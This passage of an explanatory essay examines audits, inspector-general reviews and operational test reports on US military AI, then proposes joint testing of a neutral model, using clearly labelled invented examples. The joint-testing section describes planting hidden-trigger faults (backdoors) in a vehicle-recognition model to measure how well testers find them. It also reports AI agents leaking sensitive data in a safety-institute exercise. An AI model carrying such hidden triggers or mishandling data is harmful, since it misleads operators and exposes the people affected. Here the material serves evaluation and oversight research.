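Few legislators have the time or technical staff to examine a military AI project themselves, so they rely on government watchdogs. In the US, two of these publish findings that embarrass the people they audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government on behalf of Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

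### How secret files become a public report

Suppose a congressional committee asks GAO to examine Heron, the invented program that flags possible rocket launchers in drone footage. GAO tells the Pentagon what it plans to look at and assigns auditors with the necessary clearances. They have a legal right to the department's records, and GAO can sue for most of them, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The auditors read Heron's test reports and contracts, interview its developers and users, and compare what they learn with a standard such as the Pentagon's own guidance.

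GAO then sends the Pentagon a draft, and officials normally have up to 30 days to comment. They can correct mistakes, dispute findings, and accept or reject each recommendation. GAO publishes their response. Pentagon security staff also mark anything they think outsiders should not read. If they marked the share of launchers that Heron misses in snow, GAO could give the full report to Congress and cleared officials while publishing a version that mentions gaps in Heron's testing but omits the figure.

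The department can influence which facts become public, but the auditors write the conclusions. If officials tried to classify a conclusion because it was embarrassing, members of Congress could compare the classified and public versions of the report and object.

### GAO's study of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the most direct public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its responsible-AI guidance. A Senate committee requested it in the report accompanying its 2025 defence bill. GAO surveyed 10 Pentagon components (services, commands and agencies) and asked each about one use case, a specific scenario in which it employs AI. The cases included software that recognises targets and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight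 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its descriptions of the cases to March 2026.

The questions mostly concerned the six tenets that Kathleen Hicks issued in 2021.

| What officials told GAO | Number out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| They had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 |
| They had established an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| They had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
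| They would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| They had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets | 6 |
| No requirements for their case matched the tenets | 4 |

The four teams that had not identified risks are probably more worrying than the six that had, although press coverage treated the six as a cause for alarm. Almost any AI tool carries some risk in combat, and a team has to know about a risk to manage it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may excuse a missing plan for monitoring. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction. The four officials whose requirements did not match the tenets had therefore ignored advice but had not necessarily broken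 a binding rule.

GAO also examined CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams. The division had staff in only three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026. CDAO's own records showed 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 implementation pathway as unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed it. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components can compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had prevented the division from organising meetings, according to Military Times. Officials at four components said they ran into difficulties during those months that more collaboration could have eased.

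GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out members' responsibilities and how often they meet, and that it address the division's staffing needs. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, without a charter the council might lapse again, and the department would then struggle to resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the guidance. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on responsibilities and the AI workforce.

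The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, but by 22 October it had carried out neither. CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised. The reorganisation may matter as much as the vacancies, because since August 2025 CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The people who promote responsible use therefore now work for the official in charge of developing the technology.

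### What ten cases can show

GAO cautioned that the 10 cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department, which had reported 378 use cases by February 2026. Auditors often pick cases for variety instead of drawing them at random. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a separate study of AI purchases, covers four Pentagon projects chosen to differ in purpose, type of contract and stage of development. Auditors who choose cases this way find many kinds of problem but cannot reliably estimate how common each one is.

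Even a random sample of 10 would have given only a rough estimate of how common a problem was. If four of the 10 projects had a problem, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects with that problem would run from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 46 to 280 of the 378. Finding no problems would not settle much either, because if a quarter of all projects had a serious fault, a random sample of 10 would still miss it about 6% of the time.

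However, 10 cases are enough to disprove the claim that every Pentagon AI project follows the tenets, because four officials have said that theirs does not. The findings about the division and the council are stronger than the survey results because they do not depend on a sample. For example, GAO counted the staff of the only Responsible AI Division.

The study provides good evidence on whether officials apply the guidance, but almost none on whether the guidance works, because it asked officials about their own projects and did not test any software. People tend to describe their own work favourably, so the officials' admissions are more believable than their assurances. The survey also ended almost five months before Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI in January 2026, and officials might answer differently now.

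Publishing the report gave away a little information. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty retold the descriptions of 10 American AI projects in a GAO report, apparently this one. Its readers learned that the army wants AI sensors on its future XM30 fighting vehicle to spot drones, and that US special forces are developing a system called CHAOS to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The list might help a Russian planner understand American priorities, but it doesn't describe how well any of the systems work, which he would need to know to defeat them.

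### Whether auditors know about every system

Checking that a rule covers every AI system requires a complete list of systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's first attempt at a list left out classified activities. Officials said they would fix this in later phases. The published report was the public version of one that GAO had issued the month before, with information the Pentagon considered sensitive removed.

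This is a useful model for a disclosure because the public learned that the inventory had a large gap, and roughly where it was, without rivals learning what was in it. The gap mattered more than its size might suggest, because classified projects are likely to include the most dangerous weapons.

The Pentagon has improved its records since then. By the time of GAO's study of purchases, auditors could work from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. But CDAO officials said that the figure of 378 use cases was probably too low and that they were still collecting information. It is unclear how much classified work that figure includes. GAO noted in 2025 that many civilian agencies must submit inventories of their AI use cases, but that the Pentagon is exempt. Outsiders therefore depend on auditors to learn whether the list is complete.

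The Pentagon has carried out six of the seven recommendations that GAO made in 2022. One of the six was to plan how to bring users onto a shared software platform, and GAO counted it as implemented although the Pentagon later dropped the platform. The seventh is to define who is responsible for what when the department's organisations work together on AI. In September 2024 officials expected to publish CDAO's charter the next month, followed by a directive defining those responsibilities. The charter came out that November, but in August 2026 officials were still working on the directive and on changes to the charter. They expected to finish by April 2027, five years after the report.

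### The Pentagon's inspector general

The inspector general has broad access to the department's records under a 1978 law. But the defence secretary can stop an audit that involves war plans, intelligence or certain other secrets if he judges this necessary for national security. He must then give Congress his reasons. If Hegseth blocked an audit of the Wren, the invented tank-hunting drone, some legislators should find out, though the public might not.

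In the office's broadest published study of AI oversight, the DoD Inspector General (2024) evaluated CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy. The deputy defence secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive setting out CDAO's powers, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the amount of consultation the directive needed. CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information office were unsure which of them was responsible for what. The evaluators had also planned to examine how CDAO buys and develops AI, but they postponed this to concentrate on the missing policies.

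The published report, with some details redacted, includes CDAO's reply, which neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. CDAO provided a newly approved plan for carrying out the Pentagon's AI strategy, and the inspector general closed one recommendation as a result. The inspector general's office calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers agree to act or propose a fix, and "closed" only after its own staff have verified the action, so a resolved recommendation may not have been carried out yet.

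Other audits by the office cover particular systems. One found that Pentagon organisations had managed the contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images and video, but that the Maven team had not documented how it monitored those contracts, according to MeriTalk. Another found that CDAO had not applied several required security controls to Advana, a data platform that draws on 437 other systems, MeriTalk also reported.

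On 10 February 2026 the DoD Inspector General issued a classified report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, about the agency that analyses satellite images. The public entry gives the report's title and lists one open recommendation, whose text is classified. Even this short entry has some value, because if the office later marks the recommendation as closed, outsiders will know that inspectors confirmed a fix, although they won't know what was broken. In June 2026 the office announced a follow-up evaluation of its AI recommendations (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

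### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. One of them was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office had published its evaluation of CDAO ten weeks earlier. Nothing suggests the evaluation was the reason. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials.

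The Pentagon inspector general's office has continued to criticise the department. That same September Hegseth told an audience of generals that critics had turned the inspector general's process into a weapon, and announced an overhaul. In December the office, under an acting head, published its finding that he had sent sensitive details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone, against department rules. An office fully committed to protecting the people it audits would be unlikely to publish that finding. The DoD Inspector General (2026) also lists an evaluation, published in May 2026, of how the Pentagon had carried out its plan for reducing civilian harm.

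The dismissals probably damage the credibility of favourable reports more than that of critical ones. An official who knows that the president may dismiss her without notice has a reason to soften a draft or avoid a sensitive subject, and outsiders cannot see which audits were never started. A favourable report from the office should therefore reassure them less than before. The inspector general also has fewer expert test results to draw on because, according to research cited by Tom's Hardware, Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's testing office.

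GAO has better protection. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But the president nominates each new one, and Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. GAO also depends on officials' cooperation. During a 2025 review of AI rules across the government, two White House offices declined to meet its auditors, though one sent written comments. GAO disclosed this in its report, so readers could see where the evidence was thinner.

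### Watchdogs in other countries

Several other democracies have bodies that examine secret activities and publish what they can. None is known to have published a study of how well its country controls AI in weapons.

| Body | What it can see | What it publishes | Work on military AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), Canada | Files on security and intelligence, except cabinet secrets | Edited versions of its reviews | None published; a wider review of AI has begun |
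| Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD), Netherlands | Files and systems of the civilian and military intelligence services | Reports, sometimes with secret annexes | None on weapons |
| National Audit Office (NAO), United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence records it needs for an audit | Reports to parliament | None specifically on military AI |

NSIRA has reviewed military counter-intelligence and the way Canadian forces handle human informants. When it removes a secret passage, it marks the gap and often adds a short summary, so readers can follow the argument and see how much is missing. In early 2026 Canadian media reported that NSIRA had begun a review of how security agencies use and govern AI. Its remit covers the defence department's intelligence work, so it might include software like Heron but probably not a drone that attacks tanks.

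CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch military intelligence service, has a similar limit. In 2022 it reported on the automated tools the Dutch intelligence services use to search open sources, but it does not inspect the weapons the army buys. The NAO can examine weapons programmes and often criticises their cost and delays, but its 2024 study of AI in government covered the public sector in general. British law also bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, so it could examine whether the ministry followed JSP 936 but not whether Britain should have autonomous weapons.

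India's Comptroller and Auditor General audits the armed forces and sends reports to parliament, but has kept some defence reports off its website to stop foreign rivals from reading them. China's armed forces have an audit office that answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and Russia's Accounts Chamber audits defence spending. Neither office is known to publish findings on the control of military AI. Both countries may have competent internal auditors who find serious faults, but foreigners can't tell.

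Any of these governments could narrow the gap with little effort by publishing how many audits of military AI its auditors complete each year and how many of their recommendations remain open. A government could easily invent these figures, though, unless its auditors had a record of contradicting it.

### Why an unfavourable report can reassure

A critical report lowers confidence that a ministry controls its AI well, but raises confidence that somebody looks for failures and publishes them. How much it does either depends on how likely a dishonest watchdog would be to publish the same criticism.

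Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider is 50% confident that the controls work and, separately, 50% confident that the watchdog is honest (it publishes what it finds) rather than captured. An honest watchdog publishes a critical report with probability 0.8 if the controls are poor and 0.3 if they work, since auditors usually find something. A captured watchdog publishes one with probability 0.05 in either case.

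| What the outsider sees | Confidence that the controls work | Confidence that the watchdog is honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A critical report | 29% | 92% |
| An audit without criticism | 59% | 32% |

A government that suppresses its first bad audit report makes its later good ones less convincing. Suppose the criticism is published, the ministry says it has fixed the faults, and the outsider goes back to even odds that the controls work. If the next audit finds nothing serious, his confidence rises to 73%, because the earlier criticism led him to trust the watchdog. If the watchdog had never criticised anyone, the same clean audit would raise his confidence only to 55%.

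A suspicious rival might think a state lets its auditors complain about small things to make them look independent. The October 2026 findings were about vacancies, meetings and unfinished paperwork, and a state could admit all of that while hiding a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles. If the rival thinks a captured watchdog would publish mild criticism with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, a critical report raises his confidence in the watchdog's honesty only from 50% to 52%. Findings that hurt someone powerful are harder to dismiss as staged, so the report on Hegseth's phone is stronger evidence of the inspector general's independence than even many complaints about staffing.

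Even an honest watchdog can also report the same fault for years without anyone fixing it. The recommendation from 2022 is still open, and the Pentagon has yet to finish work that GAO asked for in December 2023 on identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon told GAO that it needed more money to complete that work and expected to finish part of it by the end of March 2027. The council's charter will be an easy test of whether the Pentagon fixes the faults auditors find, because writing one would take little money and few staff. GAO will update the recommendation's public status once it confirms that the Pentagon has acted.

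## Unclassified summaries of military test results

Outsiders need test results to know whether a weapon works, because officials' answers to auditors cannot show it. Armed forces usually keep these results secret, but the United States has long published some of its own. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Every year the office reports on how new weapons performed under realistic conditions. Until July 2026 anyone could find the unclassified reports on its website.

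### From the test range to the public report

The armed services run most operational tests themselves, but the law limits their control over what happens to the results. Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires each service to promptly report all its operational test results to the director of DOT&E, who can send observers to the tests and the preparations for them. DOT&E approves test plans in advance. A contractor that helped develop or produce a system may not help set the criteria for evaluating it.

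Suppose the Army tested the Wren, the invented tank-hunting drone. Soldiers would fly it against decoys and jamming, and the DOT&E action officer responsible for the programme would assess the results. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, would store the raw data and help interpret it. The detailed findings would probably go into a classified report for Congress and the defence secretary. The yearly public report would have a few pages on the Wren, covering its purpose, its history, whether the tests were adequate, how it performed and what the Army should fix.

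By law the director must send the yearly report to Congress, the defence secretary and the service secretaries at the same time, by 31 January. This makes it harder for a service to hold back a bad verdict, although the report has an appendix for the service secretaries' comments, which suggests they see a draft. Security officials also clear documents for release, and DOT&E's *Publications* page shows that they approved the office's list of programmes, dated 14 May 2026, a week later.

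Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that the Pentagon's testing office would begin issuing two versions of its report, one for the public and one with "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which officials may not share freely. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the office's director to submit an unrestricted version whenever he submits a classified or controlled report.

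The verdicts use a few standard words. The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the year to September 2025 and gives these totals. The remaining systems in each row received a rating of "partially" or "not".

| Verdict | Rough meaning | Year to September 2025 | Previous nine years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate (the testing) | The tests gave enough evidence for a judgement | 16 of 26 | Similar |
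| Operationally effective | Troops can carry out their missions with the system | 4 of 11 | 53% |
| Operationally suitable | The system is reliable, available and safe, and troops can learn to use it | 3 of 13 | 48% |
| Survivable | The system can withstand attack, including cyber attack | 6 of 12 | 30% |

DOT&E may most often reach no verdict on new technology. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations that year, it lacked the data to judge at least one of the last three qualities. When it does reach a verdict, it can be blunt. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective* describes an earlier report that found this uncrewed Navy helicopter operationally ineffective, unsuitable and vulnerable to cyber attack.

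### Two entries from the latest report

One entry in the 2025 report describes small drones that Army aircraft launch in flight. The Army wants them to find enemy air defences, act as decoys, jam communications and, in some versions, attack. They are supposed to work alone or in a swarm, and to reassign tasks if the swarm loses a drone, without an operator directing them. DOT&E began overseeing the programme in February 2023. The Army planned an operational demonstration for summer 2024 but cancelled it because of "technology immaturity". In July 2025 it moved the programme to a faster procurement route, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it.

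The entry shows that the Army had cancelled its main realistic test and that the office responsible for checking such tests had stopped monitoring. The Army had good reason to keep this quiet, so the entry is good evidence. It does not specify what was immature, which could have been the radio links, the swarm's coordination or the software that recognises targets. It also doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, so readers can't tell whether armed versions would need senior review. The first two payloads were a decoy and a sensor, which may be why the question had not come up.

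The entry on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, covers equipment for clearing mines, including an uncrewed boat that tows either a sonar or minesweeping gear. In June 2025 the Navy secretary certified that ships with this equipment, together with other mine-clearing forces, could replace older minehunters in the Middle East. DOT&E wrote that it could not determine whether the equipment was effective, because the Navy had not supplied enough data on two parts carried by helicopters. It considered the uncrewed minesweeping system unsuitable, as it had in 2022. The Navy's programme office did not intend to run the remaining tests, so DOT&E asked the Navy either to update its test plan or to put its decision to stop testing in writing.

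Here outsiders can see one part of the Pentagon contradict another, which is more informative than either statement alone. They cannot see how many mines the system misses, at what depths it misses them, or how much the boat decides for itself. The first two facts would be extremely useful to an enemy laying mines.

### What a summary can safely contain

Details about how testers ran a trial usually help a rival much less than details about how the weapon behaved. The table sorts possible disclosures about the Wren. The results in it are invented.

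| Disclosure | Example | What a rival could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trials | 300 attack runs | Very little |
| Who ran them | An Army test unit, with DOT&E observers | Very little |
| Whether troops took part | Ordinary infantry soldiers launched every drone | Very little |
| Whether it met a preset threshold | It met the limit DOT&E approved before the trials | Little, if the limit stays secret |
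| Whether failures led to changes | Engineers fixed two faults and repeated the trials | Look for drones that still lack the fix |
| Detection range | It recognises a tank from 900 metres | Work out how early to shoot it down |
| Error rate by condition | It misses 30% of tanks in snow | Move tanks when it snows |
| Countermeasures that worked | Netting over the turret fooled it | Buy netting |

DOT&E already publishes some of the less sensitive items for ordinary weapons. For example, according to its 2025 report, the Navy fired 30 torpedoes in two exercises that May, 12 of them with new software.

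If the threshold is secret, the Army could set it low enough for almost any drone to pass. It might instead publish a comparison, such as a requirement that the Wren make no more mistakes than soldiers using the existing weapon. A rival would still have to know how often the soldiers make mistakes to work out the threshold. The threshold should also apply to the mission, not just the software. CNAS (2025) warned that technical scores for an AI component may not match how the system performs in operations. For example, a recognition model that labels 99% of test photographs correctly could still send the Wren to the wrong vehicle if the camera shakes.

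### What a run of clean trials proves

Publishing the number of trials lets outsiders do some arithmetic of their own. Suppose the Wren fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on another. The chance of n runs without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have made a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

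p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A Wren that failed once in 100 runs on average would get through all 300 about 5% of the time, so an outsider can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. If the testers saw one failure in 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

Small numbers of trials provide much weaker evidence. In 2020 DOT&E approved a plan to test a new long-range artillery rocket by firing 14 of them, supported by simulations. Without the simulations, 14 firings with no failures would leave an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. When DOT&E approved a later plan in 2025, it advised the Army to pay for more test rockets to increase confidence in the results. Testing for rare but terrible errors takes far more trials. To show that the Wren attacks an ambulance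 less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without such an attack, and they would have to simulate most of them.

A 1% bound is also less reassuring when an army uses a weapon often. If the Army launched 2,000 Wrens in a war, a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 failures.

### Why the bound can mislead

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the Wren fails in 0.1% of runs in clear weather and 40% of runs over snow, and a tenth of its wartime missions would be over snow. Its overall failure rate would be about 4%. If the testers flew all 300 runs in clear weather, it would have a 74% chance of completing them without a failure, and its wartime failure rate would be about four times the published bound of 1%. An enemy could raise that rate further by choosing to fight in snow.

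In its 2025 report, DOT&E rated testing inadequate or only partly adequate in 10 of 26 evaluations. The reasons included testing versions that differed from the fielded ones and unrealistic conditions caused by the limits of the test range. DOT&E also told the Army to test the new artillery rocket against jamming without "terrain masking", in which the ground shields a weapon from the jammer. A summary that reported only success against jamming would not show whether the ground had shielded the rocket.

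Runs may not be independent either. If the testers flew the Wren 30 times at each of the same ten parked vehicles, the 300 runs might provide little more evidence than ten, and the bound for ten clean trials is about 26%. Also, 300 clean runs with one software version don't establish for certain how an updated version will behave.

A state could make its test results look better by choosing which ones to count. If the Wren failed ten times in 310 runs and officials discarded those ten as invalid because of faulty range equipment, they could truthfully announce 300 valid runs without a failure, although the drone failed in 3.2% of all runs. They could also repeat the whole campaign and report only one without failures. A Wren with a 1% failure rate has about a 63% chance of at least one such campaign in 20 attempts of 300 runs each. No state would fly 6,000 drones for this, but simulations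 are easy to repeat.

A state can guard against selective reporting by fixing the test plan before the trials and accounting for every run afterwards, including the cancelled ones. DOT&E does part of this by approving test plans in advance and noting tests that never took place. A state could also announce that it flew at least 300 runs in each of five conditions without naming the conditions. If the Wren passed every run, outsiders would have a 1% upper bound on its failure rate in each condition, but a rival would not know whether snow was one of the five. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever counted the runs.

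### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the cuts. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. It lost two directorates, one of whose work included emerging technologies, so it may have lost some of the staff best placed to judge AI.

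Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They had gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and would matter a great deal for a drone like the Wren. For about two months they could not access the central store of test data, because a contractor ran it. They also had less of the secure space needed for classified programmes.

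The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of those programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the loss of oversight was smaller than the fall suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that one of them, a bunker-busting bomb, left the list after American aircraft used it successfully against Iran. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer needed. For example, it removed the torpedo from operational oversight in July 2025 and so never evaluated the 30 firings from May.

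Fast-track programmes are a larger gap. The Pentagon fields some weapons sooner through a procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition, and as of February 2026 DOT&E covered only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on it. Military Times (2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in the 2024 budget year to cover more of them. Action officers feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case.

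In a memo quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that cutting it would save $300 million a year and speed up weapons delivery. In a speech that November he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". His argument has some merit, because a test office can ask for more evidence than a decision needs. But the Pentagon had not published an analysis supporting the savings figure, and by May 2026 it had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing.

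The cuts most reduce how much outsiders can infer from the office's silence about a weapon. In an invented example, an outsider is 50% confident that a fast-track weapon works. DOT&E would publicly criticise a faulty weapon with probability 0.8 if it covered the programme, and would never criticise a good one. If the office covered every fast-track programme, the absence of criticism would raise the outsider's confidence to 83%. If it covered only 15 of 110, chosen without regard to their faults, the absence of criticism would raise it only to 53%.

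A favourable verdict is also somewhat weaker evidence than before, because an officer without the right expertise is more likely to miss a fault. Critical verdicts are as informative as before. DOT&E rated only 4 of 11 systems effective in the year of the cuts, a lower share than usual. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, and much of the testing came before the cuts, but the office was still publishing unfavourable findings in March 2026.

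### The reports go behind a login

On 30 July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to its staff and some contractors. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the official reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

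The worry that rivals could combine harmless releases is reasonable in principle. The 2025 report lists what test ranges lack, including a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. A rival that owns such submarines could infer that American torpedoes have had little realistic testing against them. But restricting the old reports protects very little, because rivals had up to 25 years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on 17 August, and it posted its own copies. Withholding future reports would protect more, but the Pentagon could protect the same details by removing them and still publishing the verdicts.

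POGO thinks the removal breaks the law, because one statute requires an unclassified version of the yearly report and another requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. In a letter dated 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer their questions by 26 August (Senator Warren's office, 2026). It is unclear whether he answered.

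The next report is due by 31 January 2027. If the public cannot read it, outsiders will lose their best regular evidence on whether American weapons work. They should also be slightly less confident in the weapons, because a government is more likely to hide test results when they are bad. The size of that change should depend largely on whether they believe the stated reason for withholding the report. The Pentagon also took the reports offline briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it gave printed copies to news organisations.

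### Few equivalents elsewhere

No other state is known to publish comparable yearly verdicts from realistic weapons tests. Australia's national audit office reviews the cost, delays and expected capability of the largest defence projects each year, but it has left out some details at the defence department's request. Germany's defence ministry sends parliament regular reports on major purchases, with a public part and a secret part. Both help readers find projects in trouble, but neither systematically covers how weapons perform in trials with troops.

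Elsewhere, test results tend to come out after something goes wrong. In 2021 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a review of how trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle had exposed soldiers to harmful noise and vibration. The review was frank, but it covered one known failure and does not show outsiders how other weapons performed. China and Russia announce successful tests and are not known to publish independent assessments of them. Outsiders who see only a state's successes cannot use the 3/n rule, because they do not know n, the total number of tests.

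## Testing a neutral model together

Even a careful test summary describes a weapon that troops may use in battle. Two states could avoid this by applying their military testing procedures to the same neutral model, an AI system that contains no military secrets. Each would see how the other looks for faults without seeing the AI it deploys. No rival armed forces have publicly tried this with AI. But civilian institutes already test AI models together, British and Norwegian experts have rehearsed inspections on a mock bomb, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions.

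### A protocol in six steps

The two states would need an organiser that both accept, such as a research institute in a third country.

1. **Choose the system.** It could be an open model, which anyone can download, or a simulated vehicle. It should be enough like a military system for the usual tests to make sense, since a chatbot would reveal little about how an army tests drones. The organiser gives both teams identical copies.
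2. **Agree the hazards.** The states list the failures that the tests should look for and define each one. If the list includes attacks on protected vehicles, both teams must know whether an army truck carrying wounded soldiers counts.
3. **Submit test plans before the start.** Each team gives the organiser a sealed plan with its conditions, number of trials and definition of a failure. A team then can't quietly drop the trials that went badly.
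4. **Run the tests separately.** The teams have the same time and computing power but use their own staff and methods.
5. **Exchange results at the same moment.** Otherwise the second team could adjust its findings to match the first.
6. **Explain the differences.** Each team reruns some of the other's tests, and the two work out why their results diverged.

Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe have already agreed on some of the vocabulary for the second step. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists 22 practices for testing military AI that they agreed on after almost two years of unofficial talks. Test plans should, for example, identify the catastrophic errors that could occur in operations and explain how to prevent them. The group also wanted states to publish parts of their testing procedures and share lessons. Its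 members did not speak for their governments, so the list is not binding.

### An example with planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has, so a team that finds five may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. The organiser can solve this by planting a known number of faults. Plover, an invented program, spots military vehicles in simulated drone footage. While training it, the organiser gives it 20 faults, for example by labelling ambulances with roof racks as rocket launchers, and keeps the list secret. A team's score is the share of planted faults it finds. The results below are invented too.

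| Kind of fault | Planted | Team A found | Team B found | Both found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather and light | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Confusion with protected vehicles | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Decoys and camouflage | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Hidden triggers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 12 | 9 |

Team A scores 70% and Team B 60%, but with only 20 faults, a different set could easily reverse the order. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88% for Team A and from about 36% to 81% for Team B.

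The separate rows are more useful. When the teams compare plans, they might learn that Team A ran 5,000 snow scenes and Team B only 300, which would explain the first row. Team B may have done better on decoys because it asked soldiers to design the camouflage. Together the teams found 17 faults and missed three. All three were hidden triggers, which make the program fail only when something specific appears, such as a certain symbol painted on a roof. Neither army's procedure is good at finding these.

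The overlap between the teams also helps with models in which nobody has planted anything. Team B found 9 of the 14 faults that Team A found, or 64%. If Team B is equally good at finding the rest, its 12 faults are 64% of the total, which makes about 19:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (14 × 12) ÷ 9 ≈ 18.7

The true number is 20. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to miss the hard ones, so the estimate is usually too low.

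A team could inflate its score by reporting everything that looks odd, so the organiser has to try to reproduce each reported fault and count the ones it can't reproduce against the team. Some reports will describe real faults that nobody planted, and the organiser should list these separately. It also has to choose the planted faults carefully, because if they are all obvious, both armies will look excellent.

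### Joint exercises by AI safety institutes

Government institutes that test civilian AI already follow something close to this protocol, without the planted faults. In November 2024 their international network held its first joint testing exercise, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model that anyone can download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the exercise and found that small differences in test setup could affect the results.

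In July 2025 the network published its third exercise, which covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the exercise dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and aimed to improve shared ways of testing. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work and six other members took part, but the United States did not. The members divided up the tasks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

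During that exercise, agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. Human and automated graders could also disagree about the same result because they judged the task and its context differently. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea followed up with a joint evaluation of such leaks (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026), which is the most recent joint test publicly known.

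Armies would have the same disagreement with more at stake. If a simulated drone destroyed a tank parked 30 metres from a bus, one army's graders might record a success and the other's a failure. It is much better to discover this in an exercise than after a real strike, when each side would suspect the other of lying about its error rate.

The institutes set an encouraging precedent for joint testing, but they are weak evidence that rival states would agree to it. Their members are on friendly terms and have no weapons to hide, and China does not belong to the network.

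### Trials among allies

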